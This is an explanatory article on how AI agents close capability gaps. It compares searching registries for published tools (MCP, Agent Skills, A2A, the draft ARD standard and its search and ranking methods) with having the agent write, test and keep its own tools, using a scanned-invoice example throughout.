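# Finding or creating tools and agents: how language models choose, and what makes each choice safe

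## What tools, skills and registries are, and the choice an agent faces

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing a step, acting through a tool and reading the result. A tool is a function or service that the model can call, such as a web search, a database query or a program that sends an email. The model only produces text, and the harness does everything else. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the code that wraps around the model, builds its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of the work so far. An agent can do only what its tools allow. When a task needs something that none of them can do, the agent has a capability gap. It can then look for a tool that somebody else has published or write its own. Developers disagree about which works better and which is more dangerous.

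A small office job shows the problem. A user asks an agent for monthly totals from a folder of scanned Portuguese invoices. The agent can list files, do arithmetic and fill in a spreadsheet, but it has no tool that reads scans. Each invoice is a picture of a page, with no text in it to add up. (Many current models accept images and might manage the pages unaided. The model in this example takes text only.)

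### How a tool call works

Before a model can use a tool, it needs a description of it. The tool schema is the machine-readable part of a tool: its name, its description and the inputs it accepts. A schema for the file-listing tool in the example could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "list_files",
  "description": "List the files in a folder",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
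      "folder": { "type": "string", "description": "Path of the folder" }
    },
    "required": ["folder"]
  }
}
```

The layout follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which a server offers tools to an agent. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced it. When the latest version came out in July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits. Automated builds fetch such packages again and again, so the number of developers behind that figure is far smaller, but no rival standard for tools comes up nearly as often in the literature. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a call runs as follows:

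1. The client, the part of the agent's software that talks to servers, asks a server for its list of tools and receives their schemas.
2. The harness puts the schemas into the model's context window, the stretch of text that the model can take into account at one time.
3. The model writes out a call, which consists of the tool's name and its inputs: `list_files`, with the folder `invoices/2026`.
4. The client sends the call to the server, and the server runs the code behind the tool.
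5. The server returns the result, say forty file names, and the client hands it to the model, which decides what to do next.

If the folder does not exist, the server returns an error message as the result, and the model can try again with a corrected path.

The model doesn't need to see a tool's code. It picks a tool by its name and description, which the tool's author wrote, and nothing in the exchange checks that the code matches the description. The specification requires clients to treat optional notes about a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It only recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, so a harness can follow the standard and still run every call without asking anyone.

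### Tools, skills and agents offered as a service

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. In the open Agent Skills format, the folder must contain a file named SKILL.md with a name, a description and the instructions. The agent loads a skill in stages. At startup it reads only each skill's name and description. It opens the full instructions when a task matches the skill, and runs scripts or opens further files only as needed. For example, the PDF skill in Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* keeps its form-filling advice in a separate file, which the model opens only when it has a form to fill in. The skill also includes a Python script that extracts a document's form fields.

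For the invoices, a skill might specify that 1.234,56 means €1,234.56, that the day comes before the month, and which of the printed totals includes value-added tax. A general-purpose scan reader would lack this knowledge. But instructions alone cannot turn a picture into text, so the skill would also have to include a script that does this or rely on a tool.

Some researchers use "skill" more broadly. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as any reusable procedure with four parts, S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition under which the skill applies, and π is the policy that picks the next action, which can be written instructions, code or a trained controller. T is the test for when to stop, and R is the interface through which an agent calls the skill. The paper describes a tool as having a fixed interface and making no decisions of its own. Its definition of a skill covers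 both a folder of instructions and a Python function that an agent wrote. In products, "skill" usually has the narrower meaning of a folder of instructions. A function that an agent writes and keeps for later tasks is more simply called a tool, and the store that holds it is the agent's tool library.

An agent can also hand the whole job to another agent that somebody else runs as a service. Google released a protocol for this, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the service publishes an agent card, a file that describes what the agent does, where to reach it and how to log in. The client sends a request and usually gets back a task, which it can follow through states such as working, waiting for input, completed or failed. The client does not see the other agent's model, tools, memory or plan. For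 example, the user's agent could send forty scans to a bookkeeping agent and get back a list of monthly totals, but it would not know how they were produced unless the bookkeeping agent explained. A tool on a remote server also hides its code, but if the tool only reads one page, a person can check the text it returns against that page.

These categories overlap in practice. An A2A agent typically calls MCP tools, and a developer can expose an entire agent through an ordinary tool schema.

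### Why an agent cannot carry every tool

Each tool an agent is connected to takes up room in its context window, which also has to hold the user's request, the conversation and whatever the agent has read so far. Connecting the agent to every tool to avoid capability gaps would mean fitting in hundreds of thousands of them, according to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification*.

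Developers measure that room in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that the definitions of 58 tools from five common workplace services took up about 55,000 tokens before any conversation began. The average was roughly 950 tokens per tool, but tools for GitHub, a site for sharing code, averaged about 740, and those for the chat service Slack about 1,900. Anthropic also gives a lower estimate of 10,000 to 20,000 tokens for 50 tools. At the low end of that estimate, 200 tokens per tool, the definitions of 100,000 tools would take up 20 million tokens, 100 times the 200,000-token window in Anthropic's illustration.

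Bigger context windows would make room for more tools, but models would still choose less accurately from long lists. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* reports that accuracy declines significantly at 30 to 50 tools. The most common failures are wrong inputs and wrong choices, especially between tools with similar names, such as one that notifies a user and one that notifies a channel. In the company's internal tests, replacing the full list with a search tool raised the accuracy of Opus 4 from 49% to 74%, and that of Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. Newer models have since replaced both, and Opus 4.5, the stronger of the two, gained less from the shorter list, so the threshold may well have moved, though a more capable model does not reduce the number of tokens a long list takes up.

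Tool retrieval means choosing a few candidates from a large catalogue for the task at hand. The agent keeps a handful of tools loaded along with a search tool, which compares a query with the names and descriptions in the catalogue and loads the schemas of the best matches. If other people published the entries, the catalogue is a registry, which may be public or internal to one organisation. *Tool/Agent Registry*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a registry as the place where an agent can compare tools by attributes such as capability and price. It also lists the drawbacks: a registry can become a single point of failure, and an outside operator could manipulate it or let attackers in. A tool library also needs searching once it grows, but the agent wrote its contents, so no outside publisher can add anything to it, and quite possibly no person has ever looked at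 them.

### Four ways to get the invoices read

The agent could first search a registry for something that extracts text from scanned documents in Portuguese, pick one of the results, connect to it and call it on each page. Microsoft argues for this by analogy with the early web, where hand-made directories of sites could not keep up and search engines took over. Searching suits the invoices well because optical character recognition, the conversion of pictures of text into text, is an old problem that many people have already solved, and a published tool may have had years of corrections.

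The agent could instead create the tool. It starts from a requirement in ordinary language, such as extracting the date and total from a scanned invoice. It then writes the schema and the code, and tests the code on a few invoices whose totals the user already knows. The code can call a free software package for character recognition and add what a general tool lacks, such as reading decimal commas and finding the right tax line. The agent saves the finished tool in its tool library so that it can use it again when the user returns next month.

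Both of these seem unnecessary if the agent has a general shell, a command line on which it can run any program and any code. The agent writes a short script that reads the forty invoices and adds up the totals, then throws the script away. It has no stranger's tool to vet and no library to maintain. Next month it writes the script again, which is easy if the model is good at code, but if an invoice prints more than one total, the second script may use a different one from the first.

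The most cautious position is to let the agent use only what people have approved. If the approved set includes a scan reader, the agent uses it. If not, the agent stops and tells the user what is missing. One reason for this caution is that any tool that reads invoices has access to the names, tax numbers and bank details in them. Anthropic similarly advises installing skills only from trusted sources and thoroughly auditing any others before use. The drawback is that some missing tools stay unavailable until a person has time to add them.

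Organisations can mix these approaches. GitHub's agent finder, which is built on Microsoft's specification, searches either a curated public catalogue or a company's private registry, so the agent searches only among entries that people have approved. A tool that an agent wrote can also join the approved set after a person has reviewed it. The disagreement is mostly about what an agent should do by default when it lacks a capability and nobody has given it instructions.

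### The split of 2023

Language models used tools before 2023. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back through systems such as WebGPT, which browsed the web to gather evidence for its answers. In 2023 the research split into two lines. One line worked on choosing among existing tools. *Gorilla* (2023) addressed the problem that the full set of APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another, no longer fitted into a single context, and trained a small model to work from retrieved documentation. *ToolLLM* (2023) collected 16,464 real APIs from the marketplace RapidAPI, too many to expect users to name the right ones by hand. The other line had models make the tools. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023), or LATM, a strong model writes a tool and a cheaper one uses it. *CREATOR* (2023) split the work into creation,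 decision, execution and rectification, so that a model would, for example, write a general solver for equations in three unknowns before turning to the numbers in the question. *Voyager* (2023), an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, saved working code in a growing library and reused it in new worlds.

Some agents now both find and create tools. Voyager already had to retrieve the tools it had made, and CSIRO lists Voyager's library among the known uses of a registry. *Advanced Tool Learning and Selection System (ATLASS)* (2025) deliberately combined the two in one system that selects tools, generates those it lacks and saves them for later. It also addressed a limit in LATM, which by its account could write tools only with Python's built-in libraries. Those libraries do not include a scan reader, so the limit would have mattered for the invoices. Anthropic's developer platform offers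 both tool search and a sandbox, a sealed-off environment in which the model can write and run code. Anthropic hopes that agents will come to write and evaluate their own skills. Finding tools is more mature than creating them. Anthropic now leaves tool search on by default, with some exceptions, while Hu and colleagues still count autonomous tool creation among the field's unresolved problems.

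## The case for searching first: how registries and tool search work

Anthropic's default tool search picks from tools already connected to the agent. People who want agents to search first would let them reach tools that nobody has connected yet. In June 2026, a coalition including Google, Microsoft and GitHub published a draft standard for this, Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), as Southern (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec*.

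The *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* makes the case for searching first in its introduction: "The bottleneck is no longer invocation. It is discovery." Invocation means an agent calling a tool it already has, which MCP and similar protocols have made routine. Finding the tool is still manual work. Someone has to come across it, judge whether it is any good, connect it and keep the connection working. A person can do that for a handful of well-known tools, but not for everything that vendors and teams now publish. Users also can't ask for a tool they have never heard of. The owner of the forty scanned invoices may not know that character recognition products exist, but can describe the job, and a search service can match that description to a tool.

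The simplest argument for searching is reuse. If a published scan reader misreads decimal commas, its publisher fixes the fault once for every agent that calls it. An agent that writes its own reader has to find the same fault itself, possibly after the totals have gone to an accountant.

ARD's *Interoperability*, a comparison with other approaches, also argues that publishers can add, update or retire tools without anyone changing the agent's software. This argument is strong for tools that depend on something outside the agent, such as a tax authority's filing format, but weak for a function that adds up a column.

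A published tool also has a named publisher. A company can sign a contract with the publisher, report faults to it, and drop all its tools if one causes problems. When a model has just written a function, the only party the company can turn to is the person who asked for it. However, using a published tool makes the company dependent on the publisher, which can fix the tool overnight but can also break it, withdraw it or turn it against its users.

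### What an ARD entry holds

Most existing registries work by submission: a publisher registers its tool with each one separately. Under ARD the publisher instead writes a single file, `ai-catalog.json`, and puts it at a fixed place on its own website, where any search service may index it. The details below come from version 0.5 of the draft, *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (Bu, Courtney and colleagues, 2026). Its four authors worked at Google, GoDaddy, Microsoft and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications. A scan reader's entry in the file might look like this:

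```json
{
  "identifier": "urn:air:example.com:documents:scan-reader",
  "displayName": "Scan Reader",
  "type": "application/mcp-server+json",
  "url": "<address of the server's full description>",
  "description": "Extracts text, dates and totals from scans",
  "representativeQueries": [
    "read the totals on these scanned invoices",
    "turn a photographed receipt into text"
  ]
}
```

Every entry needs an identifier, a readable name, a type, and either a link to the tool's full description or the description itself, but not both. Everything else is optional. The type shows whether the entry is an MCP server, an A2A agent, a skill or something else, such as another catalogue or a whole registry. ARD leaves the contents of each description to the relevant protocol. Publishers should include two to five sample queries to help search services match requests, because tool descriptions tend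 to be generic.

The draft is still changing. Identifiers began with `urn:ai:` in version 0.5 and now begin with `urn:air:`. The August version of *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) switched entries to JSON-LD, a format that lets an entry use terms from shared vocabularies. Existing files remain valid under that version.

### How a client checks the publisher

The identifier includes a domain name that identifies the publisher, in this case `example.com`. Without a check, anyone could publish an entry under `google.com`, so ARD's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* says a registry must verify that the domain either hosts the catalogue or is cryptographically tied to it. The tie belongs in an optional part of the entry, the trust manifest, which names an identity that the publisher can prove it controls. The manifest can also include a signature, a record of where the tool came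 from, and links to documents such as a SOC 2 report, a common security audit for service companies.

ARD's *How to build a client* sets out four checks for the agent's software to make before it connects:

1. Read the publisher's domain from the identifier.
2. Fetch the trust manifest and confirm that the identity in it belongs to that domain.
3. Look through the audit reports and other attestations.
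4. Verify the signature, which reveals whether anyone altered the record on its way from the publisher.

A tool can pass all four checks and still be useless or harmful, because they mostly establish who published it. ARD's FAQ acknowledges this, saying that trust comes "from the curation of the registry, not from the protocol". ARD leaves the final decision to the registry and the client.

specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* notes that even the identity check can be circular. Someone who can alter both the catalogue and the page that holds the publisher's key can replace both, and the forged signature will verify.

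The draft's example of a solo developer, Alice, shows another difficulty. She publishes her catalogue through GitHub Pages, with identifiers under `hf.co` and `github.com`, which belong to Hugging Face and GitHub. Neither domain hosts her file and she has no trust manifest, so a registry that followed the FAQ strictly would apparently have to refuse her. If it accepted her, a client could learn from the domain in each identifier which platform she uses, but little about Alice herself.

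### From catalogue to search result

A registry builds its index by crawling the web for catalogue files, much as a search engine crawls pages. It can look for them at the fixed address on each domain. Publishers can also point to a catalogue from `robots.txt` (the file that websites keep for crawlers), from a web page's code or from their domain's DNS records. Some registries may also scan code repositories.

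The client keeps a list of registries that its operator allows. For the invoices, it could send one of them this request:

```json
{
  "query": {
    "text": "extract text from scanned documents in Portuguese",
    "filter": { "type": ["application/mcp-server+json"] }
  },
  "federation": "referrals",
  "pageSize": 3
}
```

The registry returns up to three entries, each with a relevance score from 0 to 100 and the address of the registry it came from. A client must not treat the score as a rating of trust or safety. It checks the publisher separately, fetches the description of the entry it selects and connects through MCP as usual. A stricter filter could limit the results to publishers that list a SOC 2 report.

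No single registry has to cover everything. Microsoft expects many search services that differ in what they index and how they rank it, so that a hospital and a games studio can get different results for the same query. The `federation` setting controls whether a search includes other registries. With `auto`, the registry queries other registries itself and merges the results. With `referrals`, it returns its own results along with the addresses of other registries, and the client chooses which to query. With `none`, it searches only its own index.

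In the draft's example, a user wants to book a flight to Tokyo and file the expense report. The company's registry returns an internal expenses agent and a referral to a public registry, where the client finds an agent that books flights.

### How much of ARD is in use

Little of this was happening by the summer. API Evangelist's *ARD* (2026), a research page about the standard, reports a search for catalogues on 37,751 reachable domains that had found nine publishers by 31 July, including Zapier, Airtable and Hugging Face. None of the nine conformed fully, though four passed ARD's official test. Two of the failures came from the changed identifier prefix, which the project had introduced without a numbered release. The domains came from a list of companies that already offer APIs, so the share across the whole web is presumably lower.

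Of the eleven organisations listed as contributors to ARD, only Hugging Face and Cisco had published a catalogue. API Evangelist also queried the four reference registries and found that every referral led to another index run by the same operator. No client used any of the four registries unless a developer had connected it by hand, which is the work ARD is supposed to end.

The survey came only nine weeks after version 0.9. Southern (2026), in *Google Lighthouse Adds Audit For AI Agent Resource Discovery*, reported in September that Google had since added an ARD audit to Lighthouse, its tool for checking websites, which gives website owners a reason to take notice. Google has also promised support in its Agent Platform, so that companies can link their internal registries to the wider network. Hugging Face already runs a search service, Discover, that adds ARD's interface to its existing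 search of hosted applications. But more catalogues will not help much until ordinary agents query the registries that index them.

### The registries and directories agents use now

For now, most published tools reach agents in other ways. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers in December 2025, when it gave MCP to a new foundation (*Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*). The MCP project had opened a preview of an official server registry that September. The registry stores a short record of each server, including where to download or reach it, but not its code. It ties each server's name to a GitHub account or domain that the publisher controls. Publishers submit their records to this registry, whereas an ARD registry collects them itself. The two designs are compatible, because an existing registry can also index ARD catalogues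 and apply its own rules to what it finds.

An A2A agent card, the file that describes a remote agent, also has a fixed address on its publisher's domain. A client that knows the domain can read the card directly, but one looking for any bookkeeping agent needs an index. API Evangelist (2026) noticed that people publish cards even for services that don't use A2A, because the card is the closest thing to a common way to advertise an agent. Only the provider can write an agent card, whereas an outsider can often reconstruct a missing description of an ordinary API. Providers also get the format wrong, as the API directory APIs.io reported in *One Missing Field Keeps 53 Agent Cards Out of the Registry* (September 2026).

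Skills have spread further. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), people have published a million skills and installed them nearly 280 million times, and more than 70 agent platforms support the format, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. Many skills are in public code repositories. There are also curated directories, such as Anthropic's directory of skills built by partner companies. An administrator can install a skill from that directory for a whole organisation, and each user then has it by default but can switch it off. In this case a person searches for the skill, and the agent only decides when to load it.

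On 22 October 2026, Anthropic gave the Agent Skills standard, including its name, logo, website and code repositories, to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. David Soria Parra and Mahesh Murag are the lead maintainers, alongside engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies who take part as individuals. Jones writes in *Agent Skills*, the foundation's announcement, that a steering committee from several companies will guide the standard. Anthropic's proposed roadmap starts with numbered releases, a formal process for changes and security guidance for people who write or install skills, none of which were in place when the format reached a million skills.

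The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) now hosts ten projects, including MCP, A2A and Agent Skills, the three main formats for what an agent might find. ARD, the proposed standard for finding them, is not among the ten, although specification.website lists it as a Linux Foundation project.

### How a search ranks tools

ARD defines the format of search requests and responses but leaves the ranking to each registry. Registries and built-in tool search use the same few methods.

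The oldest of these scores shared words. BM25, the usual formula, compares a query q with a tool description d by adding up one term for every query word w:

BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(w) × f(w, d) × (k₁ + 1) / [ f(w, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / L) ]

Here f(w, d) is the number of times the word w appears in the description d, |d| is the description's length, and L is the average length in the catalogue. IDF(w) is larger for rare words, so "invoice" counts for more than "the". The settings k₁ and b limit how much a description's score can rise from repeating a word or from being long. BM25 is fast and good at matching exact names, but a tool described only as "OCR for receipts" scores zero on a search for "scanned invoices".

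Embeddings get around this. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The registry computes a vector for each tool in advance. When a query arrives, it computes one more and compares directions by cosine similarity:

cos(q, t) = (q · t) / (|q| × |t|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products. The bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths, so that only their directions affect the result. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers with no individual meaning, but suppose there are just three, which stand for reading documents, handling money and sending messages. The query "extract the totals from scanned invoices" has the vector (2, 1, 0). A tool that reads receipts and emails the results has the vector (2, 1, 1),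 and a tool that sends payment reminders has the vector (0, 1, 2).

- Receipt reader: (2×2 + 1×1 + 0×1) / (√5 × √6) = 5 / 5.48 = 0.91
- Payment reminders: (2×0 + 1×1 + 0×2) / (√5 × √5) = 1 / 5 = 0.20

The receipt reader comes out well ahead, although "receipt" does not appear in the query.

Embeddings can blur exact terms in turn. A user who wants to check a NIF, the Portuguese tax number, needs a tool that handles that number, and an embedding model may rate any tax tool almost as highly. Hybrid search combines the two methods by putting both scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and taking a weighted average:

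hybrid = α × embedding score + (1 − α) × keyword score

With α at 0.5, a tool that scores 0.70 for meaning and 1.00 for keywords gets a combined score of 0.85. It overtakes a tool that scores 0.91 for meaning and 0.50 for keywords, which gets about 0.71.

Neither keyword search nor embedding search is better in every case. *LIBRA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared them on a benchmark of scientific software. Keyword search placed 86.4% of the needed tools in its first ten results and embedding search placed 84.1%, but embedding search ranked them much nearer the top. On a benchmark of everyday apps, embedding search placed 28.7% of the needed tools in its first fifteen results, compared with 20.0% for keyword search.

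A reranker can then improve the order of the results. An embedding model processes the query and the tool separately, so a registry can compute its tools' vectors in advance. A reranker processes the query together with one candidate and gives the pair a new score. It can detect that a tool reads only English scans, but it has to run once for every candidate. Search services therefore use it on perhaps the top fifty results from a faster method.

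In agentic search, the model that needs the tool searches for it. It writes a query, reads the results and tries again. For the invoices, it might start with "read scanned invoices", see only English-language tools, and change the query to "OCR Portuguese". It can also split a large request into parts and search for each one. Every round takes time and tokens, and the model usually repeats the work when the next user brings a similar task.

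### The tools that a request does not mention

Suppose the invoices are in an online accounting service. The agent now needs three tools: one to log in, one to download an invoice and one to read the scan. The standard measure of whether a search found them is Recall@k, the share of the needed tools that appear among the first k results:

Recall@k = (needed tools in the first k results) / (all needed tools)

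If the first five results include the download tool and the scan reader but not the login tool, Recall@5 is 2/3, or 67%. Precision@5, the share of the five results that the agent needs, is 2/5, or 40%. Some studies instead report the hit rate, which counts a search as successful if at least one needed tool appears. This search would count as a hit even though the agent could not open any invoices without the login tool.

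The missing login tool is typical. People describe the result they want and leave out the intermediate steps, so a search that compares each tool separately with the request is unlikely to rank the tools for those steps highly. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, embedding search ranked a tool for changing a phone alarm first and the login tool it depends on 28th. In another, it ranked the prerequisite, a tool that converts one text notation for molecules into another, 169th.

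Their system, LIBRA, works out such dependencies before any user asks for anything:

1. For each tool, a language model reads the public description and schema and writes a contract. The contract lists sample calls, outputs that other tools might reuse, and signs of success or failure.
2. LIBRA runs the sample calls in a sandbox. If the results do not fit the contract, the model can revise it up to twice.
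3. LIBRA takes an output from one tool and feeds it to a matching input of another. If the call succeeds, LIBRA restores the sandbox to its earlier state and repeats the call with an unrelated value, or with none if the input is optional. When this second call fails, LIBRA records that one tool depends on the other.
4. Some tools change the state of a system and pass on no value, as a login may do. For these, LIBRA makes the same call before and after running the possible prerequisite, and records a dependency if the call fails before and succeeds after.

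The sandbox runs remove false links between tools that only look compatible. For example, a payment card ID and a transaction ID may both be whole numbers, but a tool that expects one will not work with the other. If both calls in step 3 succeed, LIBRA keeps a weaker link, and only if the output and input also match in meaning.

When a query arrives, LIBRA first runs an ordinary embedding search, with cosines rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It then follows the recorded links back one step from the best matches. Each prerequisite gets the average of its own score and the scores of the matched tools that depend on it, unless its own score was already higher:

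new score = max{ s, (s + s₁ + … + sₙ) / (1 + n) }

If a login tool scores 0.60 by itself and a download tool that depends on it scores 0.90, the login tool's score rises to 0.75, which could be enough to put it in the top five.

LIBRA helped most where tasks needed many tools. Tasks on AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday apps, need about eight tools on average. There, LIBRA raised the share of needed tools found in the first fifteen results from 28.7% to 40.7%, so the search still missed more than half of them. The share rose from 84.1% to 91.1% on the scientific benchmark and from 81.8% to 86.4% on BFCL, a benchmark of calls to file systems and utilities. The average gain was 7.9 percentage points. When agents searched for ten rounds, LIBRA still added 4.5 points, so repeated searching alone had found only some of the missing tools. Li and colleagues measured which tools the search returned,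 but not whether agents then finished their tasks.

LIBRA also needs a safe place to run every tool in the catalogue. A company can arrange that for its own software, but a public registry would often have no test copy of a service that moves money or sends messages. Missing prerequisites are less of a problem when a registry lists whole servers, as ARD entries often do, because the accounting service's login tool then comes with its download tool. This does not help if the prerequisite comes from a different publisher.

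### How many tokens a search saves

In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models*, Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran 140 queries through an embedding search over 121 tools from five MCP servers. They reported that tool definitions took up 99.6% fewer tokens than the full list. The search took less than a tenth of a second.

The exact figure is doubtful, because the paper reports the same 99.6% whether the search returns one tool or ten. Ten tools are 8% of the catalogue, so with schemas of average length, loading ten would save about 92%, and loading three about 97.5%. The paper's precision and hit rate are also inconsistent. They are equal by definition when a search returns a single tool, yet the paper gives 92.1% for one measure and 85.0% for the other.

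Anthropic's example also implies a large saving, independently of that paper. Its 58 tools took up 55,000 tokens, and five tools of average size would take up about 4,700, a saving of 91% before counting the search tool, the queries and the results. That percentage applies only to tool definitions, because the conversation, the invoices and everything else the agent reads take up as many tokens as before.

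Savings this large leave room for an agent to load a few extra tools. In Mudunuri and colleagues' test, recall rose from 59.6% with three results to 90.6% with ten. At Anthropic's average of 950 tokens per tool, the seven additional tools would use about 6,700 tokens. Ten tools is also well below the 30 to 50 at which Anthropic found that models begin to choose badly.

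## The case for creating tools: how a requirement becomes a working tool or agent

A registry can return only tools that somebody has already published. These cover the common jobs, but many needs are peculiar to one company or one experiment, and few people publish a tool that almost nobody else would use, so no catalogue covers this long tail of rare needs. *Beyond Static Tools* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about science, where useful functions are scattered and follow no common standard. It argues that an agent doing real science "cannot merely select tools, it must evolve them". *TOOLSMITH* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of agents that answer questions by searching the web. Developers choose these agents' tools in advance, so a new type of question has to wait until a developer adds a tool for it.

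A tool made for the task also fits it. *CUAWright* (2026) describes an agent that operates a desktop computer and had to find records of medical visits in 2024 among the files on the desktop. It wrote a small program that combined all the image files into one picture, which it read instead of opening each file in turn. Nobody would look for such a program in a registry. The agent could have done the task without it, but more slowly. In the same test, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol saved at least one code file in 85% of its tasks.

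The third argument is that an agent which keeps its tools improves with use. *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (2026) points out that an agent can run a working tool in a single step instead of reconstructing the procedure. Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSpatial*, tested whether keeping tools also raises accuracy. Their agent answers questions about space, such as whether a chair moved between two photographs or only the camera did. It built a library of tools and written skills on about a fifth of the questions in ten benchmarks, without seeing the correct answers. The researchers then froze the library and tested the agent on the remaining questions. Its average score rose modestly, from 62.0 with the starting library to 65.4. With only the new tools it scored 64.0, and with only the new skills 63.8. The model was Gemma4-31B throughout, so the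 gain came from the library. Libraries built on a single benchmark still added about 1.75 points on 18 others.

### From the requirement to the schema

For the forty invoices, the user's requirement might be "Read the date and the total from each scan so that I can add up each month." The model still has to decide whether to make one tool or several, what each takes as input, what it returns, and which total the user means.

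Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Genesis*, treat these decisions as a separate stage. Their benchmark gives a model a requirement, and the model has to produce both the schemas and the code of a working MCP server. They write the probability of a particular result as a product:

P(schema, code | requirement) = P(schema | requirement) × P(code | schema)

The first factor is the probability that the model derives this schema from the requirement. The second is the probability that it writes this code from the schema. If a model got the schema right 80% of the time, and the code right 75% of the time when it had the right schema, it would get both right 60% of the time.

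The general rule of probability has P(code | schema, requirement) as the second factor. Xia and colleagues leave the requirement out, which amounts to assuming that whoever writes the code sees only the schema. Anything missing from the schema is then lost. For the invoices, a careful schema could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "read_invoice",
  "description": "Read one scanned Portuguese invoice. Returns the issue date (YYYY-MM-DD) and the total in euros including value-added tax, or an error if the page shows no such total.",
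  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "file": { "type": "string", "description": "Path of the scan" }
    },
    "required": ["file"]
  }
}
```

Suppose the description were only "Read the total from an invoice". Code that returned the first amount labelled "total" would satisfy it, but on some invoices that is the amount before tax. The code would run without an error, so nothing would prompt a repair, and tests derived from the same schema would pass. An agent that later found the tool in its library would read the same vague description and could not tell which total the tool returned. A programming mistake usually shows up sooner, because the schema at least specifies what the code should have done.

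Xia and colleagues' design can separate the two kinds of failure because the model writes code from a correct reference schema in one setting and from its own inferred schema in the other. A developer can also reduce the problem by letting the model see the original request while it writes the code, as Sun and colleagues' ToolSmith does.

### Running, repairing and keeping the tool

Once the model has written the code for `read_invoice`, the agent runs it on tests, each of which consists of an input and the output it should produce. An ordinary test checks typical use, and a boundary test checks an awkward or invalid case:

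- **Ordinary test.** The input is a scan dated 03/04/2026 with a total of €1.234,56. The tool should return 2026-04-03 and 1234.56.
- **Boundary test.** The input is the second page of a long invoice, which shows no total. The tool should return an error.

A tool built for American date and number formats would fail the ordinary test, because it would read the date as 4 March and the total as little more than one euro. The boundary test catches a tool that returns 0 when it finds nothing. The 0 would make the month's sum too low, and the user might never notice.

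When a test fails, the model reads the error, changes the code and runs it again. When Xia and colleagues allowed up to ten steps of running and fixing, the share of Gemini 3 Flash's servers that started properly rose from 14% to 98%. A failed start is easy to detect, but a wrong invoice total causes no crash, so the model can detect it only if somebody supplies an invoice whose total they already know.

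The model could also write code that works only on the three invoices it was shown. A held-out test, which the tool's author does not see while writing the tool, guards against this. According to the survey *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026), a system called Agent S4 hides its validation tasks from the agent that builds the interface, then deploys the version that does best on them.

A tool that passes goes into the tool library with its schema and code. The library then needs pruning because similar tools make the right one harder to pick, which is much the same reason that an agent can't carry every published tool. In one of Lu and colleagues' tests, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 43% of materials science questions correctly with a library of 100 tools and 33% with 500. Pruning usually means merging near-duplicates and deleting tools that the agent rarely uses. Rare use is only a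 rough guide, though, because some tools, such as one for the annual tax return, are needed just once a year.

### The early tool makers

The first systems had only some of these steps. *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (LATM) could add a third model, the dispatcher, to the maker and the user so that the system made tools as requests arrived. The system cached each tool for later requests of the same class, as *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) describes. LATM's six test tasks were well-defined ones, such as sorting words, applying the Chinese remainder theorem and scheduling meetings. LATM did not yet improve a tool after using it on new cases, though this was planned.

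CREATOR introduced a harder test of 2,000 problems that existing packages could not adequately solve. ChatGPT scored up to 75.5% on this test when given hints, according to *A Survey of Useful LLM Evaluation* (2024). CRAFT (2024) created Python tools for mathematics, questions about tables and image classification, and retrieved them when a problem needed one. Voyager built its library by trial and error in Minecraft, where the game showed whether code worked. TroVE (2024) also trimmed its library regularly.

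Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues (2025) observe in *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* that LATM, CREATOR and CRAFT could not install outside software or run system commands. The tools these systems made were therefore short functions.

### Test-Time Tool Evolution

Lu and colleagues' system, Test-Time Tool Evolution, was released in January 2026. It makes tools while it is solving a problem and can begin with an empty library. Its aim is to solve as many problems as possible with a small library, which the paper expresses as maximising the sum of

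(1 if the problem is solved, otherwise 0) − λ × (number of tools in the library)

over all problems, where λ sets how heavily each extra tool counts against the system. Finding the best possible library would take too much computation, so the system works one problem at a time:

1. A model splits the problem into operations that a program can carry out, such as converting a pressure from kilopascals to pascals.
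2. For each operation, the system searches the library and reuses a function that is similar enough. If there is none, the model writes one.
3. A verifier checks that the new function is valid Python, that it runs, and that it suits the scientific field. If it fails, the system does not keep it and can fall back on reasoning or a one-off program.
4. The system splits a function that passes into smaller ones that each do a single thing, because a later problem may need only one of the parts.
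5. It compares each small function with those in the library and rejects it if the similarity to any of them exceeds 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical.
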